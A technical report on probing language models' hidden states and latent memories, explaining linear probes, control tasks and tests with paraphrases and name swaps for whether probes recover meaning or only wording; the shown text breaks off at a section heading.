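# Whether probes on a model's latent memory recover labels that depend on meaning or only on form

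## What are a latent memory, a label defined on it and a linear probe?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers, called vectors, which people can't read directly. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these vectors, leaving the network frozen, to predict a label such as the part of speech of a word, who has the key in a story, whether a statement is true, or whether a request is harmful. If the probe also does well on texts outside its training set, the vectors contain information that correlates with the label. That information may be about the text's wording rather than its meaning. For example, harmful requests tend to share certain phrasings, so a probe that detects only the phrasing can score as well as one that detects the harm, at least until somebody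 rewords the requests.

### Where a model keeps what it has read

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as having one part that gathers information across token positions, followed by a feed-forward network. Each layer outputs a new vector, called a hidden state, for every token. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a text as a trajectory through the spaces of hidden states, at the end of which the model converts its vectors into probabilities for the next token. In the Llama family of models, the vectors contain from 2,048 to 16,384 numbers.

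Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at each token can reflect only that token and those before it. Many probing experiments use the hidden state at the closing full stop because it can reflect the whole sentence.

In a transformer, the commonest design, the memory of earlier text grows with the text. At each layer the model computes from every token's vector a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. To process token $t$ it computes a query $q_t$, compares the query with all the keys so far, and takes a weighted average of the values:

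$$y_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j)}\,v_i$$

A key that matches the query gets a large weight. This operation is called attention, and the stored keys and values are called the KV cache. The model therefore stores quantities computed from the hidden states, not the hidden states themselves, though probing experiments usually read the hidden states. The cache loses nothing, but it takes a lot of memory. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) gives its size as 25.77 gigabytes for a fairly small transformer (1.5 billion parameters) after 128,000 tokens.

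A smaller memory compresses the text into a few vectors. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) describes one such method, called gisting, which places special "gist tokens" between the text and a question about it. The gist tokens can attend to the text, but the question and the answer can attend only to the gist tokens. Training on correct answers therefore teaches the model to store in the gist tokens whatever information from the text the answers need.

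A vector of $d$ numbers at $b$ bits each stores at most $d\times b$ bits, and a token from a vocabulary of size $|V|$ carries at most $\log_2|V|$ bits, so 2,048 numbers of 16 bits have room for about 1,931 tokens of Llama's vocabulary. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) searched, separately for each text, for a single input vector from which a frozen model would reproduce the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, they succeeded for texts of up to 1,568 tokens. Encoders that compress text without such a search can store only about ten tokens per vector without loss. The search also worked for up to 792 tokens of randomly drawn words, so a memory vector can evidently store wording even when the text has no meaning.

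Recurrent models keep a state of fixed size and overwrite it as they read. *LinearKV* (2026) writes the update at token $t$ as

$$S_t = T_t\,S_{t-1} + u_t$$

where $S$ is the state (a matrix), $u_t$ is what the new token adds and $T_t$ determines how much of the old state survives. In Mamba-2, a well-known recurrent design, $T_t$ amounts to a single number, so everything already in the state shrinks by the same factor. If that number were 0.9 at every step, a contribution from fifty tokens back would have shrunk to about half a percent of its size. Gated DeltaNet, a rival design, shrinks the state most along the direction of the current key, which clears room for new content under that key and spares the rest. The saving in space is enormous: the Mamba-2 counterpart of the 1.5-billion-parameter transformer above needs 26 megabytes, whatever the length of the text. Many recent models are hybrids,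 with a few attention layers among mostly recurrent ones.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat all of these as one kind of object, a compact memory with room for $B$ bits, and derive a floor under the error rate of any answer computed from it:

$$P_{\text{error}} \ge \frac{H - B - 1}{\log_2 |Y|}$$

Here $H$ is the number of bits the answer carries once the question is known, and $|Y|$ is the number of possible answers. A yes/no label carries at most one bit, so the right-hand side is never positive and limited capacity alone never rules out such a label. A more serious problem is that a memory formed before the question arrives must divide its capacity among all the questions that might be asked, and it may well drop the one fact a later label depends on.

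In research on AI agents, "latent memory" often has a narrow sense. In *NextMem*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) define it as the $L$ vectors of $d$ numbers each that an encoder produces from a text of $n$ tokens, where $L$ is much smaller than $n$. Their own system produces 15 vectors. They distinguish latent memory from textual memory, which stores notes as text and looks them up, and from parametric memory, which changes the model's weights. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) uses a broader definition that covers anything a model carries in its internal representations, including KV caches and hidden states, whether it was produced deliberately, reused from earlier computation or compressed from something larger. This report uses the term in the broader sense, to mean hidden states, compressed memory tokens or a recurrent state. All of these are efficient to use but hard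 to inspect, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval*, and that difficulty is the main reason for probing them.

### From text to situation to label

Take the text $x$: "Ana picked up the key and handed it to Ben." It describes a situation in which Ben has the key and Ana does not. That situation is the latent state $z$. (The two terms are easy to confuse. The latent state belongs to what the text describes, the latent memory to the network.) A label is a function of the situation,

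$$y = g(z)$$

and with $g$ as "does Ben have the key?" the label is yes, although the words "Ben has the key" appear nowhere in $x$. Another $g$, such as "has the key changed hands?", gives another label from the same $z$. The model receives only $x$ and computes from it a vector $h$. The probe receives only $h$, and its task is to predict $y$.

A grammatical label does not depend on $z$. Whether "handed" is a verb depends on the sentence, and the word would still be a verb if Ana had handed the key to Carol.

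*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns this picture into a definition. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, the data are camera images, and the simplified state is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a model of the room if a simple function of its internal vectors gives the same position as looking at the room itself would. In the notation above, the probe's output for $h$ must equal $g(z)$ for any $z$ the text describes. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) similarly assumes that hidden variables $z$ generate the observed data $x$, and treats understanding as recovering $z$ from $x$.

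Whoever supplies the labels $y$ for training a probe needs access to $z$ independently of the model. Experimenters can generate texts from situations they specified in advance, which makes $g(z)$ exact. For truth or harm, they mostly rely on human judgement, so $g$ is only as precise as the instructions given to the labellers.

### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe for image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers: one can put them in at many places at once, and they do not affect what they measure. For a vector $h$ and a set of possible labels, the probe computes

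$$\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights per label and $b$ has one constant per label, so $Wh+b$ gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ plus that label's constant. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than all nearby ones but not the best overall.

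Suppose the hidden state has only two entries and the label is who has the key. Training has produced the weights $(2, -1)$ and the constant $0.5$ for Ana, and $(-1, 2)$ and $-0.5$ for Ben. A new text gives $h=(0.5,\,1.5)$. The scores are

- Ana: $2\times0.5-1\times1.5+0.5=0$
- Ben: $-1\times0.5+2\times1.5-0.5=2$

Since $e^0=1$ and $e^2\approx7.39$, the probe gives Ben a probability of $7.39/8.39\approx0.88$ and Ana $0.12$.

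With two labels, only the difference between the scores matters, and the formula reduces to $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$ with $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this version to predict whether a sentence is grammatical from the last token's hidden state, and adds a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data. In the example, $w=(-3,3)$ and $b=-1$, so the two labels are equally probable along the line $h_2=h_1+\tfrac13$. The probe labels texts above the line as Ben and texts below it as Ana. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the boundary is a flat surface instead of a line, and the label still depends on which side of it a text falls.

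A linear probe cannot recover every label that the vectors determine. If the "Ben" texts were at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and the "Ana" texts at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the vectors would determine the answer, but no straight line would separate the two groups.

Studies of probes often use four measures of success. Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. For example, if 90 of 100 requests are harmless, always answering "harmless" gives 90% accuracy. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Matthews correlation is the correlation between predicted and true yes/no labels. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is near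 0 for guessing, even when one label is much more common than the other.

### Why keep the probe so weak?

The usual stronger alternative to a linear probe is a small neural network with one or two hidden layers, which could easily handle the four points above. However, a strong enough probe can compute the label itself. The vectors at the bottom of a language model determine the words of the text, so a probe as capable as a language model could rebuild the story from them and work out who has the key. It would score very well, but we would learn nothing about the layers above. Li and colleagues restrict the readout function to a simple class for this reason, and *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives much the same reason for choosing linear probes.

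A linear probe measures how accessible a label is in a model's hidden states, which seems more useful than the amount of information they contain for finding out what the network has worked out from its input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports that Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most complex probe, because it gives the best estimate of how much information about the label the vectors contain. They are right about information, but processing never adds information about the input, so the raw text always contains at least as much about the label as any hidden state does. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information and accessibility by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file as raw code. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture. In ResNet-50,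 an image-recognition network, the error of their linear probes fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last, even though the amount of information could not have increased.

The extra capacity of non-linear probes often adds little. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compared linear and non-linear probes as detectors of false answers by three language models, in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. Over 18 comparisons, the non-linear probe's largest gain in AUC over the linear probe was 0.03, and its largest loss was 0.19, for one model on the mixed language. In the viewpoint study, non-linear probes raised accuracy but did not change the ranking of the models or the pattern across layers.

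High scores from non-linear probes are also less trustworthy than those from linear probes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained a two-layer probe to name the colour of an object, and the right answer was among its top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. The same kind of probe did as well or better, at 88 to 99%, on control labels unrelated to the colour. Linear probes are less likely to score well on unrelated labels, but they sometimes do, so they need controls too.

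### Why a weighted sum can be enough

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) offers an explanation of how a weighted sum could recover who did what from a vector that represents a whole sentence. If the model just added up one vector per word, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would have the same vector. The explanation builds on an older idea, the tensor product representation, which treats a sentence as fillers (actor, chef) in roles (subject, object). In this account, the network has a vector $f$ for each filler and a vector $r$ for each role, multiplies each filler vector by its role vector to form a small matrix $f r^\top$, and adds up the matrices.

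Small numbers show why this works. Let actor be $(1,2)$ and chef $(3,0)$, and let the subject role be $(1,0)$ and the object role $(1,1)$. For "the actor will see the chef" the sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Now take the vector $u=(1,-1)$, whose dot product with the subject role is 1 and with the object role is 0. Multiplying the matrix by $u$ gives $(4-3,\;2-0)=(1,2)$, which is the actor's vector with no contribution from the object. Each role has such a vector as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

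On this account, a hidden state is approximately a linear transformation of the matrix plus a constant. To read off the subject, we undo the transformation as well as possible, multiply by $u$ and compare the result with each known filler. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single $W$ and $b$, giving a linear probe that needs no training on labels.

Zhang and McCoy built such probes for sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. For EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns a sentence into one vector for search, the constructed probe identified the subject in 100% of unseen sentences and an ordinary trained probe in 99.8%. For ModernBERT, another model of that kind, the figures were 89.6% and 99.3%. The filler-role formula reproduced at least 90% of the variation in the vectors of such models, but only 64 to 74% in three general language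 models, so it misses a good part of what a language model stores at the full stop.

They trained a small recurrent network to reverse sequences of six numbers, which it did without error. A linear probe on the network's final state identified the first number of the sequence only 58.7% of the time, even though the state must have contained that number for the network to output it later. So when a linear probe fails, the label may still be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

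The experiments don't show whether the roles depend on grammar or on meaning. Zhang and McCoy assigned the roles by hand and used a single sentence pattern, in which the grammatical subject is always the person who sees, helps or teaches. A passive such as "the chef will be seen by the actor" would distinguish the two, because the chef is the subject but the actor is the one who sees. A probe trained only on the fixed pattern could have learned either.

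## Which labels depend on meaning, and how can that be checked?

A label depends on meaning if it stays the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its content, but flips when a small change in wording changes the content. Turning the sentence into the passive tests the first condition, and swapping two names tests the second.

### Four versions of one sentence

In this example, the label is whether Ben has the book at the end. The table shows the correct label for "Anna gave Ben the book", its passive form, a version with the names swapped, and a version in which Ben passes the book on. The other columns show what four simple programs would output for each sentence.

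| Text | Correct | Word count | Parser | Parser with a rule for passives | Event tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna gave Ben the book. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben was given the book by Anna. | yes | yes | no (wrong) | yes | yes |
| Ben gave Anna the book. | no | yes (wrong) | no | no | no |
| Anna gave Ben the book. Ben passed it on to Carol. | no | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) | no |

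The word count uses only how often each word occurs. The original and the swapped version contain the same five words, so it must give both the same label, which is wrong for one of them. It labels the last version correctly only because "Carol" appears there.

The parser finds the grammatical subject and objects of the opening sentence and treats the subject as the giver, which fails when the sentence is passive. A rule for passives fixes this, but with that rule the program is already labelling semantic roles (who did what to whom). It still cannot combine two events. The event tracker stores the current holder of the book and updates it after each sentence, from Ben to Carol.

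A parser that used only the last sentence would also correctly label Carol as the book's holder, but only because she was the last person to receive something. To detect this, a dataset needs texts such as "Anna gave Ben the book. Ben passed Carol the salt", after which Ben still has the book.

The test needs both paraphrases and name swaps. An experimenter who uses only paraphrases can't tell a probe for possession from a probe for topic, because the answer to "Is the text about a book?" also stays the same when the sentence is made passive. Swaps alone don't rule out a probe for word order, since the answer to "Is Anna the first word?" also changes when the names are swapped.

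### Meaning relative to a weak reader

The event tracker computes the situation $z$ from the text $x$ alone, so every label $g(z)$ in the table is also a function of $x$. It is therefore more useful to define dependence on meaning relative to a class of weak readers, such as classifiers that use only word counts, than to require that a label be impossible to compute from the words. Under this definition, a label depends on meaning when no member of the class can predict it well on the dataset in question.

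For word counts this is easy to guarantee. Let $c(x)$ be the vector of word counts and $x'$ the text with the names swapped. Since $c(x)=c(x')$,

$$w\cdot c(x)+b = w\cdot c(x')+b$$

for any weights $w$ and constant $b$. If the correct labels of $x$ and $x'$ differ, the classifier gets exactly one of them right, so on a dataset made of such pairs it scores 50% whatever its weights.

A slightly stronger reader, one that counts pairs of adjacent words, can work out who has an object at the end of some texts. Suppose that Anna always starts with the book and every sentence has the form "Anna gave it to Ben", with the names varying. The number of times "to Ben" occurs minus the number of times "Ben gave" occurs is 1 if Ben has the book at the end and 0 if not. For example, after "Anna gave it to Ben. Ben gave it to Carol. Carol gave it to Ben", the result is $2-1=1$. A weighted sum of word-pair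 counts therefore gives the right label for texts of any length, even though the task seems to require tracking events. A perfect probe score on such texts would be weak evidence of anything more than these counts.

The trick fails when an event's effect depends on the situation. "Anna gave it to Ben. Ben and Carol swapped what they were holding" leaves Carol with the book. Reversing the two sentences leaves Ben with it, though the word pairs within each sentence stay the same. Experimenters therefore need to match their baselines to their texts. The next section describes a stronger control, which keeps the texts and changes the rules for interpreting them.

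In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning more strictly, as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. What speakers intend to communicate usually concerns things outside language, and Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form can't learn this relation. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages without ever seeing what they are about, and eventually takes one person's place. Its replies are convincing in small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful reply because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

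By this standard even the event tracker lacks meaning, since its entry "Ben" has no link to Ben. A model's vectors could still track who has the book, because that can be worked out from the text. Probes trained on labels of this kind can't show whether the model also connects the word "book" with actual books. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) narrow the question similarly. They argue that grounding, common sense and logic belong more to thought than to language, and choose semantic roles as a kind of meaning closely tied to language itself.

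### The usual tasks, from form to meaning

The labels that researchers commonly probe for run roughly from form to meaning as follows.

| Label | What decides it | A shortcut that often works |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The word and its grammatical context | Memorize each word's usual part of speech |
| Dependency (which word attaches to which) | Grammar, sometimes helped by meaning | Link words that are close together |
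| Acceptability (whether speakers find a sentence natural) | Grammar, but also plausibility and length | Estimate how probable the sentence is |
| Semantic role | Grammar together with the verb's meaning | Treat the subject as the doer, or guess what is plausible |
| Sentiment | The writer's attitude | Count words like "awful", which fails for "not awful at all" |
| Entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) | The content of both sentences | Check how many words they share |
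| Entity state (who has what, what is where) | All the events so far | Pick the name mentioned last |
| Truth | The content and the facts | Look for "not", or for names that often occur together |
| Harmfulness | Likely consequences and the labellers' rules | Look for typical phrasings |

The order is a poor guide to how easy the shortcuts are. Sentiment depends on meaning, yet word counts alone can predict it fairly well. The same may be true of harmful requests, so it is very important to compare probes for that label with word-count baselines.

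The labels at the top of the table don't depend purely on form either. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) gives the example of "I ate the mango with a spoon" and "I liked the twist in the plot", which have the same sequence of parts of speech. But "with a spoon" modifies "ate", while "in the plot" modifies "twist", and seeing this requires some idea of what spoons are for.

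Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) documented one such shortcut in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. They tested linear probes that recover dependencies from distances between word vectors, and found that the probes were biased towards linking neighbouring words. When the researchers put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

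In ordinary text, semantic roles can often be guessed from what is plausible. Denning and colleagues give the example "the ball was kicked by the boy", where nobody needs grammar to tell who did the kicking. In "the chef was pushed by the painter", either person could plausibly have done the pushing. For entailment, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which successful models often relied on shared words and failed when the experimenters broke the link between shared words and entailment. For instance, "the lawyer saved the author" shares every word with "the author saved the lawyer" but doesn't entail it.

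### Do similar vectors mean similar content?

Denning and colleagues applied both halves of the test to four models released between 2018 and 2023: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They compared the vectors of 94 sentences like "the lawyer saved the author" with the vectors of each sentence's passive and of a version with the two nouns swapped. In all four models the swapped version was closer to the original, though it describes the opposite event. The effect was weakest in Llama 2, where it still held for an estimated 77 to 91% of the sentences. The 117 people who rated the similarity of the same kinds of pairs judged the passive closer.

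This doesn't show that the vectors lack the roles. Distance adds up differences in all the entries, whereas a probe can pick out a few of them. Suppose the first two entries reflect wording and the third reflects who saved whom:

- original: $(5,0,1)$
- passive: $(0,5,1)$
- swapped: $(5,0,-1)$

The original is $\sqrt{50}\approx7.1$ away from the passive and only 2 away from the swapped version, but a linear probe that reads the third entry is right every time.

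Denning and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier to decide whether two sentences assign the same roles. They used twelve constructions to write 1,200 sentences about giving, such as "the man gave the woman the milk" and "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained the classifier on ten constructions and tested it on the other two. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged somewhere between 59 and 67%, but its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5% depending on which constructions they held out. This suggests that the classifier had learned quirks of particular constructions.

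By contrast, the same method reached 79% using the attention weights of a single component in BERT. BERT evidently computes something close to semantic roles, though the sentence vectors that experimenters usually probe may reflect them only weakly. Comparing the roles in two sentences is also harder than naming the giver in one, so an ordinary probe for the giver might do better than these results suggest.

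Rizwan and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models. Each item is a triplet of an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ and a distractor $d$ with similar words and different content:

- anchor: "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
- paraphrase: "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
- distractor: "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

A triplet counts as a success if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. For a set $\mathcal D$ of triplets and the distance $d_\ell$ between vectors at layer $\ell$ (after rescaling each vector to length 1), the success rate is

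$$SR_\ell=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in\mathcal D}\mathbb I\big[d_\ell(a,p)<\min\{d_\ell(a,d),\,d_\ell(p,d)\}\big]$$

where $\mathbb I$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random distances would give one third, since any of the three pairs could be the closest.

The tests covered versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two embedding models, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Shared wording distorted the distances at every depth, though less so in the later layers. Additional training to follow instructions raised the success rate in the later layers but did not remove the problem. The embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor was about a different person or place. They did much worse when only an attribute or a relation changed, for example when a motorcycle was parked outside a building instead of inside.

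Probes commonly use the last token's vector, but it usually did worse than the average over all tokens when the distractor named another person or place. The difference was smaller on distractors like the one with the cupcake.

The bias has practical effects. BERTScore is a tool that grades summaries by comparing hidden states. In 64% of cases, it scored a text that copied the document's wording without summarizing it at least as high as the real summary. Rizwan and colleagues also changed single facts in a model by editing its weights. The model's top prediction then changed for 56.6% of unrelated prompts with similar wording, against 49.3% of those with different wording. This modest gap means that wording affects the model's outputs as well as the distances between its vectors.

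### Can one remove form and keep meaning?

Acevedo and colleagues tried to separate the two in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech and different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". The average, or centroid, should keep what the sentences share, their grammar, while the rest roughly cancels. For meaning, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages. To remove a centroid $s$ from a sentence vector $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that points in the direction of $s$:

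$$x' = x-\frac{x\cdot s}{|s|^2}\,s$$

With $x=(3,4)$ and $s=(2,0)$, for instance, $x'=(0,4)$.

They then measured how well a linear probe could predict a sentence's sequence of parts of speech, and how often the sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest candidates. The table gives the best result over all layers.

| What they removed | Grammar probe | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
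| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| The sentence's grammar centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Another sentence's meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Another sentence's grammar centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The method is simple but separates out grammar cleanly. It is less clear what information about meaning the centroid contains. Finding a paraphrase among some 2,000 sentences on different subjects requires little more than recognizing the subject. "We must carefully observe the rules" and its paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care" also share the words "rules" and "must". The test included no distractors with the same words and different content, so it checks whether the centroid can match reworded sentences but not whether it can tell such distractors apart.

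On a second measure, based on which sentences are close neighbours, removing the grammar centroid made paraphrases noticeably less similar, even though it had improved the search for them. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that grammar and meaning are only partly separable. In the middle layers, the two centroids together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors.

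In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) probed for grammaticality, a label that depends on form. Their probe is simpler than the usual linear probe. They averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences ($\mu^1$) and of ungrammatical ones ($\mu^0$), took the difference $\theta=\mu^1-\mu^0$, and classified a new sentence $x$, after centring its vector, by the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. They trained it on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested it on 67 datasets that each target one grammatical construction. A probe counted as successful on a dataset if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. Across 25 models, the success rate ranged from 13% of the datasets for the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, to 94% for one with 14 billion.

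Ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable and implausible, so the probe might have detected one of those properties instead of ungrammaticality. Li and Kim therefore trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Testing on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that were all implausible lowered accuracy by about one point on average.

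In transfer tests, probes trained on one grammatical dataset succeeded on average on 56% of the grammatical datasets, but on only 11% of datasets about plausibility, truth and other properties of content. Probes trained on the content datasets likewise succeeded on about 11% of the grammatical ones. The grammar probe worked as well as before after the component of $\theta$ along the direction for a content property was subtracted.

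So the direction for grammaticality is largely separate from the directions for content, although some transfer remained. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to probe for content, but accuracy was modest, at around 67% in English for the five strongest models. Probes trained on English worked nearly as well on other languages in the Llama models, but much less well in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

### When probes for grammar use meaning

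Conversely, a probe meant to detect grammar may rely on what the words mean. In "the dog chased the ball", a probe could link "dog" to "chased" because dogs chase things. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" lacks such clues because it is grammatical but nonsensical.

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained two kinds of dependency probe on ordinary sentences, then tested them on sentences in which invented words with suitable endings replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. This removed much of the meaning but kept the grammatical links the same. One kind of probe found on average 15.4 percentage points fewer of the links in BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, though for BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. With the other kind, which predicts distances in the sentence's grammatical tree, BERT's lead over a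 simple baseline shrank by 53% and RoBERTa's by 77%, and GPT-2 fell just below a baseline that links every word to its neighbour.

Some of the loss may come from the invented words, which probably weren't in the models' training data. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by substituting real words that occur elsewhere in the same grammatical context. They also trained some of the probes on nonsense, as Maudslay and Cotterell had recommended. A linear probe on RoBERTa labelled the smallest phrase containing two given words. It scored 84.4% on normal text and 73.7% when two thirds of the words were replaced in both the training and the test sentences. Its lead over a probe trained on random labels fell only from 59.9 to 56.2 points. Most of the probe's score therefore doesn't depend on the sentences making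 sense.

The remaining drop is hard to interpret because some of the altered sentences are ungrammatical, such as "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group." *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) added rules for five languages to prevent such errors. In small samples, raters accepted 73 to 87% of the resulting sentences in German, English and French, compared with at most 36% from an older method. Dependency probes still did worse on the nonsense sentences than on the originals, but they kept most of their accuracy. The loss was larger for models that process text only from left to right than for models that use the whole sentence.

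Together these experiments suggest that probes for grammar benefit from meaning to a limited extent, and that using invented words exaggerated this benefit. This fits the results of Diego-Simón and colleagues, who found that a word's predictability had little effect on the accuracy of dependency probes, while distance and deep nesting had a large effect.

### Is there an order across the layers?

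Probing a late layer could avoid much of this trouble if models processed form first and meaning later. Studies of BERT around 2019 suggested such an order, from words to grammar to meaning, but newer results make it doubtful.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes across 25 models and six languages to recover a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense). Linear probes recovered the dictionary form with 80 to 100% accuracy in the first layers, but their accuracy then fell steadily, to about 30% in one model. Accuracy on inflection stayed at 90 to 100% from the first layer to the last in nearly every case. Small non-linear probes lost less accuracy on the dictionary form, so the later layers evidently still contain much of that information.

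Rizwan and colleagues found that linear probes for the exact token were most accurate in the early layers and least accurate around the middle of the network. Accuracy improved after that and declined again near the end. Scores on several standard tests of meaning also dipped in the middle layers, and the triplet test scores were lowest there. By contrast, Acevedo and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-V3, paraphrases were most similar in the middle layers and grammatical similarity was high throughout.

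The two studies may conflict less than it seems. Acevedo and colleagues mention that in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, one of the models Rizwan and colleagues used, paraphrases become similar earlier than in DeepSeek-V3 and then less similar for a while. The studies also use different tests, and a layer can place paraphrases close together because they share a topic, yet place a distractor with the same words even closer. The best layer for meaning therefore depends on the model and on how meaning is measured. No layer studied so far is free of the influence of wording, so a probe on a late layer needs paraphrases and swaps in its test data as much as a probe on an early one.

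## Does the probe read the meaning or work it out itself?

When a probe correctly labels who has the key in story after story, the model may have computed the answer, or it may have stored only the words, from which the probe computes the answer. Tests with paraphrases and swapped names can't distinguish these cases, because a probe that correctly interprets the words would pass them too.

### Random labels

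Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing a probe on a second set of labels that have nothing to do with language. For part of speech, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its context. "Dog" might count as a preposition throughout. A probe can learn such labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They call this a control task, and define

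$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real labels}-\text{accuracy on the control labels}$$

They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with these results (in %):

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones, so the probe evidently used its extra capacity to memorize. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting such probes at the time, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy. For grammatical links between words, the control rule attached each word to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on this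 control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, so the probe relied more on word identity there.

A control task of this kind detects only one shortcut, looking up each word in a memorized table. Even a good score on the control task may not come from the probe's own learning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that random labels can still be present in the vectors, because the vector identifies the word and the word determines its label. The method tested in that paper scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, although the paper's other tests suggested that the method learns little by itself. Belinkov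 adds that control tasks suit labels of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

Researchers have since adapted it to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

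### The text already contains the answer

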